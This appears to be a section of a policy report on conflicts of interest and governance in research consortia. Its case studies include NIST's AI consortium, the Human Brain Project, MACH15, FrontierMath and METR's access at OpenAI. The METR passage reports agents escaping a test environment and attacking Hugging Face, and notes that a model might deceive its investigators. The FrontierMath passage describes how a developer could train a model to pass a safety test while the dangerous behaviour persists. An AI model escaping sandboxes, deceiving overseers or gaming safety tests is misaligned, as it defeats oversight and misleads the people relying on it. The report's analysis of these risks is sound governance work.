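Unlike the students in the coin-jar experiment, members of a research board know the subject, discuss proposals with colleagues and have reputations to protect, so the experimental findings may not apply to them. This objection is weakest for the journal experiment, whose participants were experienced reviewers doing their normal work. More than half of those surveyed had also reviewed grant applications. However, the journal hid the authors' names, whereas grant panels often know the applicants and may already have a view of their ties. Even so, a bare declaration is unlikely to have a large effect on a panel's scores.

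Gifts would probably sway board members in the same direction, since the effect appeared even without any prospect of reward, and board members have such prospects. The size of the effect is much less certain. A board member who must defend a choice to colleagues cannot easily support a clearly worse proposal, but real proposals are rarely so easy to rank, and colleagues would struggle to notice a small preference for the one a donor favours.

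Whether disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate probably depends on whether anyone can check their claims. A panel with several specialists could correct an inflated claim about published methods. It would be less able to check a claim about a model that only the adviser's company had seen, which would put it closer to the students' position. The physicians' distrust of industry is the finding least likely to apply to AI programmes, because studies of other physicians did not reliably find it.

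None of these experiments took place in an AI research consortium, and none randomly assigned recusal, a concealed funder or a lottery for grants. The case for those rules rests partly on logic. If a panel has approved 20 projects and money remains for ten, drawing lots prevents a company from picking its favourites, regardless of anyone's psychology. We would need evidence to know whether the company would still contribute on those terms. Panel members also cannot favour a backer's project if they do not know which backer will pay for it, but researchers who redeem a company's credits will always know who supplied them.

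A programme could test recusal with a design like the one John and colleagues used. Two groups of reviewers would score every proposal, and one group, chosen at random, would also receive comments from the company whose model the project would examine. If that group scored tests of the company's model lower than the other group did, but scored other projects similarly, the programme would have direct evidence of how the company's input affects reviewers. It could then decide whether the technical knowledge in the comments was worth their effect on its choices.

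## Case reports of publicly run programmes: the NIST AI consortium and the Human Brain Project

Most of the evidence about sovereign partners comes from following single programmes over time, because researchers cannot randomly assign governments to redirect research programmes. The most useful AI example is a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. The consortium has had two sets of aims under two presidents, and NIST published both.

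### From "safe and trustworthy AI" to "super intelligence"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a public notice, invited companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies to help develop ways to measure AI systems. The work was meant to promote "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. Each selected organisation had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a US federal laboratory works with outside partners. Members were to contribute in kind, with expertise, models, data, infrastructure or meeting space.

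The notice tied the project to an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, reported that President Trump rescinded that order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. In March 2025, Wired reported that a revised CRADA no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "responsible AI". A month later, Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

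The formal public notice came in May 2026, 14 months after Wired's report. In it, NIST (2026) renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revised its scope and cited new legal and policy grounds. By 20 October, NIST had changed the wording again on the page where organisations apply to join.

| | November 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the measurement science | Development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI | May: development and use of AI; October: development of "super intelligence" |
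| Policy basis | Biden's executive order and NIST's own framework for managing AI risks | A 2020 law on AI, an executive order by Trump and his AI Action Plan |
| Expertise sought | 17 fields | 11 fields |
| Models, data and products from members | To support safe and trustworthy AI systems | October: to support the development of super intelligence systems |
| Openness | The work "will be open and transparent" | October: members receive the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes |

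"Superintelligence" is probably just a new name for AI here, though it usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported in September that Trump had officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence". NIST published its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), long before the renaming and last modified it on 30 September 2026. The consortium's application form still has a question about what "AI expertise" an organisation would bring.

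The list of expertise is better evidence that the aims have changed. Seven fields from 2023 are missing from the 2026 list: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), cooperation between people and AI, and methods that study technology together with its social setting. NIST added one field, security vulnerabilities, which may cover part of red teaming.

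The change in the purpose of members' contributions matters most to an organisation that supplies something scarce. A company or laboratory that offered a dataset in 2024 to make AI safer could now find it supporting a programme with a different purpose. A charter could prevent this by recording the purpose of each contribution and requiring the contributor's consent to any other use.

### What continued under the new name

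NIST stated in its May announcement that the consortium would continue "some of its previous work". In NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, this became "much". The announcement lists six task groups:

- draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements
- tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI
- gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation
- misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in language models, with the US intelligence research agency IARPA
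- templates for documenting datasets, models and tests
- measurement and evaluation relevant to chemical and biological security

Several of these focus areas would fit a programme with "safety" in its name. NIST restarted the earlier consortium's chemical and biological group, so that work remains despite the change of aims. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, also lists monitoring systems after release and authenticating digital content as focus areas. Authenticating digital content was among the nine tasks in the 2023 notice.

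Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* reports that Trump's plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk framework. The task group on language models will nevertheless study misinformation, among other problems, to help make the models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. A NIST programme can evidently still study a subject that the government has ordered removed from the framework, so outsiders should not infer an agenda from vocabulary alone.

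Other subjects have no obvious successor. One task in 2023 was to study how people in different settings understand and use AI, but none of the six groups has this as its stated purpose. The group on language models has "Bias Effects" in its full name, but NIST's description does not mention unfair treatment of particular groups of people. NIST expects the consortium's activities to broaden, so these omissions may not be permanent.

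The changes also reveal little about whether the US government still tests advanced models, because NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does that work under separate agreements. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists agreements with leading AI developers that give the centre access to models before and after release. The developers also waive their terms of service so that the centre can look for security weaknesses. Finding out whether political priorities had affected those tests would require records from the centre, because the consortium's task list does not cover the tests.

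### The choice members had

Existing members did not need to reapply, but they had to decide whether to accept the new aims. In the formal notice, NIST wrote that members "may be asked to sign amendments", but the announcement on the same day used the firmer wording "must sign". By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active CRADA.

The FAQs explain how to correct a misspelt name or replace the lead researcher, but they describe no way for members to object to the revised scope or vote on it. NIST also states on its application page that it may change the consortium's activities to match current government priorities. A member could accept the amendment and argue for safety work inside a task group, or decline it and presumably leave.

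Under DESCA, the old text stays in force if any partner refuses to sign an amendment. NIST also needs a signature from each member, but a refusal affects only that member's own participation. None of the more than 280 organisations could therefore preserve the 2023 programme by withholding consent.

Some members would lose more than others by leaving the consortium. A large AI developer with its own testing agreement would still have a direct channel to NIST, but a small non-profit without such an agreement would lose its place in discussions of draft standards, which NIST intends to submit to the private bodies that write the final versions. The organisations most attached to the old aims may therefore have had the strongest reason to stay.

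Some organisations may nevertheless have left. NIST counted more than 290 organisations under the consortium's CRADA in March 2026 and more than 280 in May, but its member list had only 190 entries on 20 October. NIST doesn't explain the difference. Some organisations may have refused the amendment, while others may have been slow to sign, merged or lost interest. If new members have joined since May, the number of earlier members missing from the list is larger than the drop in the total.

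Groups focused on AI safety have not left in large numbers. The October list includes METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, as well as the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and GovAI. It also includes the National Fair Housing Alliance and Black in AI, whose interests are closer to the fairness work that NIST no longer lists. Their membership does not show that they approve of the new aims, since they may have decided that they could do more as members.

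NIST could remove much of this uncertainty, without naming anyone, by publishing how many members signed, declined or did not reply.

### One permitted statement

When the consortium began in 2024, NIST published members' comments on it. Victor Peng, then president of the chipmaker AMD, looked forward to working on "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Neither AMD nor AIandYou, whose comment NIST also published, is on the October 2026 list.

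The amended CRADA allows members to make only one statement about the consortium. In it, they say that they are collaborating with NIST on a measurement science to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". They also say that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, and refer readers to the 2023 and 2026 notices. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" if members go beyond this text, but does not specify the action.

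Members may repost news about NIST's AI work on social media if NIST was the original source. If they plan an opinion piece or similar external article, they must send the draft to NIST, whose staff will work with its press office to "review and clear" it. The rule on public statements covers what members say about the consortium, so the clearance rule probably has the same limit. The FAQs do not confirm this, so a cautious university could conclude that an article criticising federal AI policy in general also needs approval.

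A question about how members may describe themselves on LinkedIn prompted the rule. NIST has a good reason for some restriction, because a company could use its membership to suggest that a federal agency had approved its product. But a ban on claims of endorsement would be enough to stop this. The rule also prevents members from explaining publicly that a task group dropped a study, or that they disagree with the new aims.

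The clause quoted in the FAQs limits public statements, but it does not establish whether NIST can review, delay or refuse a research paper, and the FAQs do not mention papers. That depends on the CRADA's provisions on publication and confidential information, and NIST provides the CRADA template to qualifying applicants. An organisation considering membership should ask whether it could publish an unfavourable measurement without NIST's approval, and whether the limits on public statements continue after it leaves. Until someone checks the signed agreement, the evidence supports the claim that members' public comments are restricted, but not that their research is censored.

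The limits on comment matter more because outsiders have little other information. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The promise of open and transparent work had therefore gone largely unfulfilled even before it disappeared from the text. The problem began under Biden, but the present administration's restriction on members' comments makes it worse.

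A member organisation's CRADA with NIST must name everyone who takes part through that organisation, including informal helpers, and new people cannot start until NIST has completed the paperwork. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct who had access to a task group, but not who proposed or opposed a change to its work.

### May an elected government redirect its own programme?

NIST says it is making the changes to broaden the consortium to support innovation, investment and adoption as well as measurement. It also wants to promote American AI technology. NIST describes the new measurement science as "mandated" by the AI Action Plan, though FedScoop describes the relevant part of the plan as a recommendation.

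Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, offered a narrower rationale in July 2025. FedScoop reported that he wanted NIST to go "back to basics" by producing the best standards and measurement methods, which industry could then use for whatever evaluations it liked. On this view, a measurement agency should not also decide which dangers matter most. The argument is weaker because the new programme promotes the adoption of American products, which is also a policy choice.

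The government has a fairly strong democratic case for the change. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's order and replace it with an approach based on free speech and "human flourishing". Voters could read that promise before the election. The original consortium's priorities also came from a president's order, so it is hard to argue that one president could set its direction but the next could not. If members had been able to veto the change, a group that included many AI companies could have overruled an elected government on the use of a public agency.

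Critics object to political influence over technical judgements. Brookings regards the instructions to NIST and federal buyers as close to top-down censorship. Whitford notes that NIST has long guarded its reputation for scientific integrity, but has faced conflicts between science and politics before. Both sides can be right if they are discussing different decisions. An elected government may decide that NIST should spend less on fairness and more on biological security, but it has no comparable claim to decide what a fairness test finds or which of two measuring methods is more accurate.

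Members had contributed staff and data for a stated purpose, so even a legitimate change of priorities affects them. A charter could entitle them to written notice, reasons, and time to finish or publish existing work. NIST published a notice and reasons in May 2026, but if Wired's report is accurate, members had received a contract with different aims more than a year earlier, and the public learned of it from a journalist.

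A government can also change a programme's agenda through staffing without changing its stated aims. In February 2025, Meyer reported that the administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation, which made them especially vulnerable to dismissal. Although this was only a plan, it shows why an audit of a publicly run programme should include staff and budgets. Otherwise, the audit could miss a task group that remains on the website for years with no one to run it.

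### The Human Brain Project: recipients who made the decisions

The Human Brain Project shows that a publicly funded programme can become unbalanced even when no government intervenes. This large European Union research programme ran from 2013 to 2023, with the Swiss university EPFL as its original coordinator. It aimed to build computing infrastructure for brain research and to simulate the brain on supercomputers.

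In 2014, the Human Brain Project's leaders prepared a plan for the next phase that removed a group working on cognition from the core programme. Neuroscientists responded that July with an open letter to the European Commission, arguing that the project had become too narrow and that its management was not open enough. They asked for an independent review and said they would not apply for the associated funding unless the Commission addressed their concerns. Hundreds of researchers signed, including many from outside the project.

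The dispute went to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich. In their 2015 report, the mediators criticised the concentration of decisions among a few people. The project's coordinator chaired its decision-making bodies and also belonged to the advisory boards to which he reported. The mediators also found conflicts of interest, because people who helped decide how to divide the project's money led groups that received some of it.

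The Commission paid for the Human Brain Project, but scientists inside it could shape the agenda in favour of their own fields, which is a different problem from a funder's influence over a grantee. They might have done so sincerely, since researchers who have spent their careers on simulation are likely to think it important. Declaring their employers would have revealed little, because everyone already knew who they were and what they studied. Recusal would also have been difficult, because nearly everyone with a seat had a stake in the budget.

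The mediators recommended making the governance structure independent of any single partner and returning cognitive and systems neuroscience to the core of the project. The project dissolved its three-member executive committee in 2015. It later introduced a board representing the partner institutions and separated scientific planning from overall supervision. Cognitive research also regained a place in the programme.

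The Human Brain Project's reform dealt more fully with concentrated power than with conflicts of interest. A board of partner institutions spreads power more widely, so three partners who favour one field can no longer decide alone. But its members still represent organisations that receive money, and a majority could still agree to exclude a minority's subject. The Health Effects Institute goes further by having studies chosen by an outside research committee whose members do not represent the recipients.

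The mediation had its own conflict of interest, since Jülich was a partner in the project. This does not make the findings wrong, and they were uncomfortable for the project's leaders. But a programme that wants critics to accept a mediator's report, whether favourable or adverse, should name a mediator from outside the partnership before any dispute begins.

AI safety consortia could easily reproduce the original problem. Suppose the coordinator of a nine-partner programme leads research on interpreting neural networks, and three of the other partners do similar work. Under DESCA's rules, the votes of these four partners can be enough to move money away from tests of released models. A charter could require outside scientists to review any proposal to end a whole line of research and to publish their advice before the vote.

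The open letter mattered because researchers could describe the dispute in public. Many signatories were outsiders, who could have spoken under almost any contract, but outsiders often depend on participants to explain what happens inside a programme. Under a rule like NIST's, participants in the Human Brain Project would have needed clearance to comment, and critics might have learned about the excluded work later or in less detail.

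### State-owned investors and foreign governments

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state-owned investor or a foreign government changing the agenda of an AI safety programme. In the NIST case, a government changed a programme it runs itself. Britain did the same when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and, Meyer reports, decided to drop bias and disinformation. Canada publicly announced that its contribution to the UK-led Alignment Project was restricted to Canadian research, but this condition on its own money is not evidence that it controlled how other funders' money was used.

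The worry is still reasonable. Suppose a state investment fund owns part of an AI company that contributes computing power to a safety programme. The fund might ask the company to discourage research on surveillance, and the company might then decline to supply the model needed for such a study. The fund would have influenced the programme's research without having a vote or being listed as a partner.

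To document such a case, an investigator would need to connect the decisions of the investor, the company and the programme. Correspondence or board minutes could show what the investor asked for. The company's messages to the programme could show whether it passed on the request, and the programme's records might show why the study disappeared. Evidence of the investor's shareholding would show only that it had a possible way to exert influence. The company could have refused the request, or disliked the study for its own commercial reasons.

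Existing safeguards do not cover this route well. NIST screens every applicant and admits foreign organisations, and PolicyRisk reports that it may impose further security requirements on groups doing national-security research. These checks may keep sensitive information from a hostile state but do not necessarily reveal who influenced a choice of topic. NIST's October list contains no foreign ministry or state investment fund, but it includes many companies and does not identify their shareholders. European grant recipients must report changes in ownership, but a minority stake acquired before the grant might go unnoticed.

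The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that this never happens, because few people would see the request and those who did might have signed confidentiality agreements. The absence is not evidence that it does happen, either. A programme should require its commercial partners to disclose large state shareholdings and any right of those shareholders to appoint directors, but it should not assume that every such shareholder exerts improper influence.

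### What two cases can establish

The NIST case shows that a government partner will sometimes use its power to redirect a programme, and that hundreds of members may have no collective means of stopping it. Clauses that grant this kind of power therefore matter in practice, such as the one in the British department's grant contract that lets it change a project's scope by letter. The Human Brain Project shows that scientists who receive the money can also narrow an agenda, and that public criticism can sometimes reverse the decision.

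As case reports, these two cannot show how often such things happen or whether governments interfere more than companies do.

The effect on research is even harder to establish, and the two cases are much better evidence about who could make decisions than about which discoveries those decisions prevented. NIST published so little about the first consortium's results that outsiders have no good baseline for judging the second, whose work was due to resume in earnest only in August 2026. In the Human Brain Project, the leadership, the research plan and the available technology all changed over several years, so any improvement or decline in its science after 2015 could have had many causes.

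## Case reports of company-funded research

A company's influence over research comes from what it can withhold, such as money, data, a model or permission to publish. It cannot rewrite a public programme's official aims, which the US government did with NIST's consortium. The cases below come from medicine, social media and AI, and each has enough public evidence to show who could decide what.

### MACH15: talks with funders before the call

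The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial (MACH15) began in February 2018 to test whether moderate drinking protects the heart. Researchers randomly assigned participants to have one drink a day or none. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), planned to contribute $20 million. Private donors committed $67.7 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). The donors included the drinks companies Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2020), Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge put the five companies' share at about two thirds of the $100 million trial.

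The trial did not depend on the companies' data, and they had no formal vote on its design. Their money passed through a separate charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, and NIH's principles required the agency to award research funding competitively. But NIAAA officials thought the trial was highly unlikely to go ahead without industry money, which gave the companies some informal authority.

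The researchers approached Diageo in 2013. Trade associations joined the talks, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies, an industry body, collected scientific comments from other producers. Executives discussed whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate unfavourable results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. Years before anyone had enrolled, a researcher assured the industry that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe". The advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out that these attempts to win over the companies appeared to have begun before NIH invited applications.

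An NIH working group reported in June 2018 that NIAAA staff had inappropriately sought the companies' money and had "effectively steered funding" to a researcher of their choosing. It also found that the officials' dealings with industry appeared to intentionally bias the scientific case towards showing a health benefit. The working group wrote that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". Reviewers commissioned by NIH warned that the trial had too few patients and too little follow-up to assess cancer properly. Its main outcome left out heart failure.

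Mitchell and colleagues argue that officials, researchers and executives produced the biased design together. The e-mails they quote show executives making suggestions, but not the researchers adopting any particular one. This gap may not weaken the argument much, because a funder has little need to edit a plan that researchers wrote to attract its money.

Scientific American reported that NIH's advisory council voted unanimously to end the trial and that the agency's director, Francis Collins, questioned whether its results could still be credible. By then the trial had enrolled 105 people and used $4 million of public money and $11.8 million of the donations. According to Healio (2018), Anheuser-Busch InBev had stopped funding it on 9 June, six days before NIH announced its decision. NIH also promised "appropriate personnel actions", according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate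 drinking will be terminated after scathing report*.

There was less evidence of reform. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2020 that NIAAA's director was still in post and that NIH had not published a second internal review. The researchers stood by the scientific integrity of their decisions. The public also lost a randomised trial of a question that older observational studies had not settled.

Conflict rules that take effect when a grant begins would have come too late for MACH15. A charter should therefore require officials to record contacts with possible funders from the first approach. The people who raise the money should not also write the call for proposals. The Health Effects Institute gives that task to outside scientists.

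### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a public funder, kept Amazon further away from the awards in the programme on fairness in AI that they launched together in 2019. Each intended to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The programme covered fairness in AI generally, so its projects probably depended less on Amazon's data than a study of Amazon's own products would have.

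NSF alone chose the winners, after its standard review. NSF stated on the programme's page that Amazon would have no role in selecting proposals, and Amazon Science said the same when NSF chose 13 projects in 2022. This rule addresses one of the failures in MACH15, because a company that takes no part in selection cannot reward a favoured team. AIwire (2019) reported that the rule had done little to reassure sceptics, who worried that Amazon and other technology companies were gaining undue influence over guidelines on fairness.

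Amazon was more visible in the call for proposals. NSF put the company's name and logo at the head of the 2019 and 2021 calls. The programme description also uses phrases such as "NSF and Amazon expect", so researchers would reasonably take its priorities to be Amazon's as well as NSF's.

The call's open-ended list of topics included transparency, accountability and harmful biases, according to Columbia University's *NSF Program on Fairness in AI in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021). These were uncomfortable topics for a technology company, but NSF also promised in the call that funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF explained that framing questions around real data and systems would let technology companies apply the results quickly.

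A proposal for a better way to detect bias in hiring software fits both aims easily, but one to study whether employers should stop using such software fits less well, because one possible answer would reduce acceptance of AI. The team could still apply, but might reasonably guess that its chances were poor and propose something else. NSF's reviewers, however independent, would then never see the more awkward question. Applicants might also avoid studying Amazon because it would pay for part of their grant.

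It isn't clear how much of the wording Amazon influenced. NSF has its own reasons to want research that people can use and could have written the whole text without any request from the company. A researcher could compare the joint calls with NSF's earlier funding for fairness research to see whether the emphasis changed, but a dated list of who proposed or removed each topic would be better evidence.

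Public funding records are also incomplete. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the award budgets it links to include only NSF's share. Readers can learn that Amazon supported a project, but those figures don't show how much it paid. Budgets in the 2021 call were $600,000 to $1 million per project, so Amazon's share could be substantial.

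### The Facebook and Instagram election study

Universities need the cooperation of Meta, Facebook's owner, to experiment on Facebook users' feeds, whereas they can study fairness in AI without Amazon. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta supplied the platforms, the data and its own researchers' work, but did not pay the outside academics. The academics and Meta staff ran experiments that changed what consenting users saw, for example by altering how the feed ranked posts or by removing reshared posts.

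The academics had the final say over the papers. They also helped choose the questions, data and experimental design, according to Andrew Guess, lead author on two of the papers (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the work as an outside observer and was free to comment on it publicly.

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta quoted Wagner's summary that the changes to users' feeds had not reduced political polarisation. Removing reshared posts had reduced political knowledge.

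#### "Independence by permission"

Wagner judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he discussed the problem, which he called "independence by permission". The academics were independent because Meta had agreed to it. They could publish whatever they found, but they could not have run the experiments without Meta's consent and could not compel it to cooperate in the next election.

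Wagner's best example is the order of the papers. Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first, according to UW–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. Wagner suggested that this could be read as an attempt to make the absence of large harms the first big story, though he did not present it as proof of motive. Even if every paper were accurate, the order would still affect public debate, because lawmakers and journalists tend to pay most attention to the first results.

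The academics defend the project on the grounds that the alternative was much worse evidence. They told Times Higher Education (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023) that the project had shown the huge value of making such data available, but they also warned against copying its terms. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reported that Wagner found flaws in the process but thought Meta had mostly kept its promises.

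Wagner's criticism and the academics' defence are compatible. Researchers may be right to accept a good offer of access once, but a government would be unwise to rely on companies to keep making such offers. Wagner's presence was a safeguard because the public learned from him about the argument over the papers' order, although an observer who can report pressure may be unable to stop it.

#### Changes to the platform

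A later dispute concerned changes Meta made to its platform during the study. Such changes matter because the experiments compared an altered feed with the usual one, and Meta controlled both.

Suppose the usual feed contains ten misleading posts in every hundred and the altered feed contains four, so the experiment tests the effect of removing six. If the company temporarily cuts the number in the usual feed to five because of an election, the difference falls to one, and the experiment will probably show little effect. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those weeks, but the result may reveal little about the feed people see the rest of the time.

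A company may have good reasons to change its platform during an election, so a charter should not forbid such changes. The charter could require the company to give the researchers a dated log of every change that might affect the comparison, and to let them publish the log with the results. Researchers need the log even if they control the text of the paper, because they cannot describe changes they do not know about.

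### FrontierMath: late disclosure and access to the answers

The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that tests the mathematical ability of AI models rather than their safety. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, and Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot.

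OpenAI owns the problems and has access to their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model that December. Epoch then named OpenAI in the paper, but did not explain that the company owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. OpenAI had used the benchmark to promote o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the model scored 25.2%, compared with 2.0% for the previous best.

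Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI was funding it. A contractor made the complaint public in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and wrote that most contributors probably expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. The contract only partly explains why contributors were not told about the funding. Epoch acknowledges that it could have told them an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

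None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the company's reported score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld set. Even so, outsiders had to trust OpenAI about a result that an independent benchmark should have let them check.

#### What the remedy can detect

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also publishes a list of its larger donors, and *Support us* records a $70,000 grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. Our World in Data now mentions OpenAI's funding alongside the benchmark's scores. But OpenAI remained a customer of Epoch and commissioned a further set of harder problems.

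The withheld solutions are a stronger safeguard than disclosure because Epoch can use them to test for an unfair advantage, while disclosure alone leaves readers to guess. A model that had learned the available solutions should do noticeably worse on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks.

However, fifty problems are enough to detect only a large gap. If a model scores about 25% and the withheld problems are as hard as the other 250, its scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also receives the text of the withheld problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, although that would be expensive.

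The same terms would be more dangerous in a safety benchmark. A developer with the answers to a mathematics test could make its model look more capable than it is, but with the full contents of a test for dangerous behaviour, it could train the model to pass while leaving the behaviour unchanged elsewhere. People might then rely on an unsafe model. A safety programme should therefore keep both the problems and the solutions of its withheld set from every company whose models it tests.

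### METR's terms at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and explained the terms of its access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

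METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for the company's models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. It used the credits to analyse the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and acknowledged that it could not rule out deception by the model in that analysis. The in-kind support therefore affected the reliability of the method as well as its cost.

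The three investigators spent six days on the premises of OpenAI, which held the evidence. There they could request datasets and question staff, but they could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated that model and said its own researchers could not use it either.

| Matter | What METR could do | What OpenAI controlled |
|---|---|---|
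| Questions | Answer seven agreed questions | Added one of the seven and set the dates that the investigation covered |
| Excluded subjects | Note them in its report | Its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope by agreement |
| Publication | Describe the general scope and terms freely | Could redact any other non-public information |
| Redactions | State whether they removed anything important | Limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 |
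| OpenAI's own report | Publish separately | Did not show METR its report before publication |

Before the agreement, METR had called for investigations with a wider scope, including whether a developer's training caused the misbehaviour and whether its planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that such an investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

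OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. METR praised this cooperation. It also wrote that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it had worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of its judgement calls. METR stood by its conclusions, and its disclosure helps readers assess them. But the pressure exists because METR needs a company's permission for its next investigation, just as the election researchers needed Meta's.

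A reader of the LessWrong version of METR's report called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. One comment is poor evidence of what experts think, but it points to a power the investigators lacked, a legal right of entry. With that right, they would not have to worry about being invited back.

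METR's statement on redactions is easier to copy, and it helps readers judge deletions by a company that both hosts the research and is its subject. METR, which had seen the deleted material, stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report noted. A research consortium could let authors attach a similar statement to any paper from which a partner has removed material.

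### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a membership body in which companies and civil society groups discuss how to develop and use AI responsibly. It is not a research fund, but its small members and the small partners in a consortium can face the same problem of what to do when they have a seat but little influence.

When the digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could be only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. The member companies controlled the products and practices Access Now wanted to change, and the group had no power to impose such safeguards on them.

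The Partnership on AI published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a policy paper, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. A civil society group could therefore lend its reputation to the organisation without readers knowing whether the group had influenced, opposed or even discussed a particular paper.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its published letter, it wrote that it valued what it had learned from other members but that civil society's role was shrinking. The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that the organisation worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour. That work may well have had effects that outsiders could not see, but a member has little reason to stay if it cannot see them either.

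By leaving, Access Now ended its implied endorsement and made its complaint public. Its departure did not give the remaining civil society members more influence, and it removed one critic from the discussions. An advocacy group can usually leave because it can continue its work elsewhere. A university team that leaves a consortium might lose a model that three of its doctoral students depend on. Under DESCA, it would also need the other partners' approval to withdraw.

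Leaving is therefore a stronger remedy for partners that need little from the programme than for those that need a lot. A charter can reduce this difference by letting a departing team keep its results and finish experiments it has started. It should also let the team publish its reasons for leaving, to warn people outside the programme.

### Matching the failures to decisions

The table assigns each failure or weakness to one of the seven decisions that a charter must allocate, and shows how outsiders learned of it.

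| Decision | Case | Failure or weakness | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | MACH15 | Officials and researchers discussed the trial's design with companies that might pay for it | Reporters' freedom of information requests, then NIH's inquiry |
| Agenda | METR at OpenAI | The subject of the investigation helped to set its limits | METR's report |
| Call text | Fairness in AI | Amazon's part in drafting the call is unclear | The published calls |
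| Selection | MACH15 | NIAAA staff steered the money to one researcher | NIH's inquiry |
| Access to models and data | FrontierMath | A company whose models took the test had most of the answers | A contractor's post and Epoch's account |
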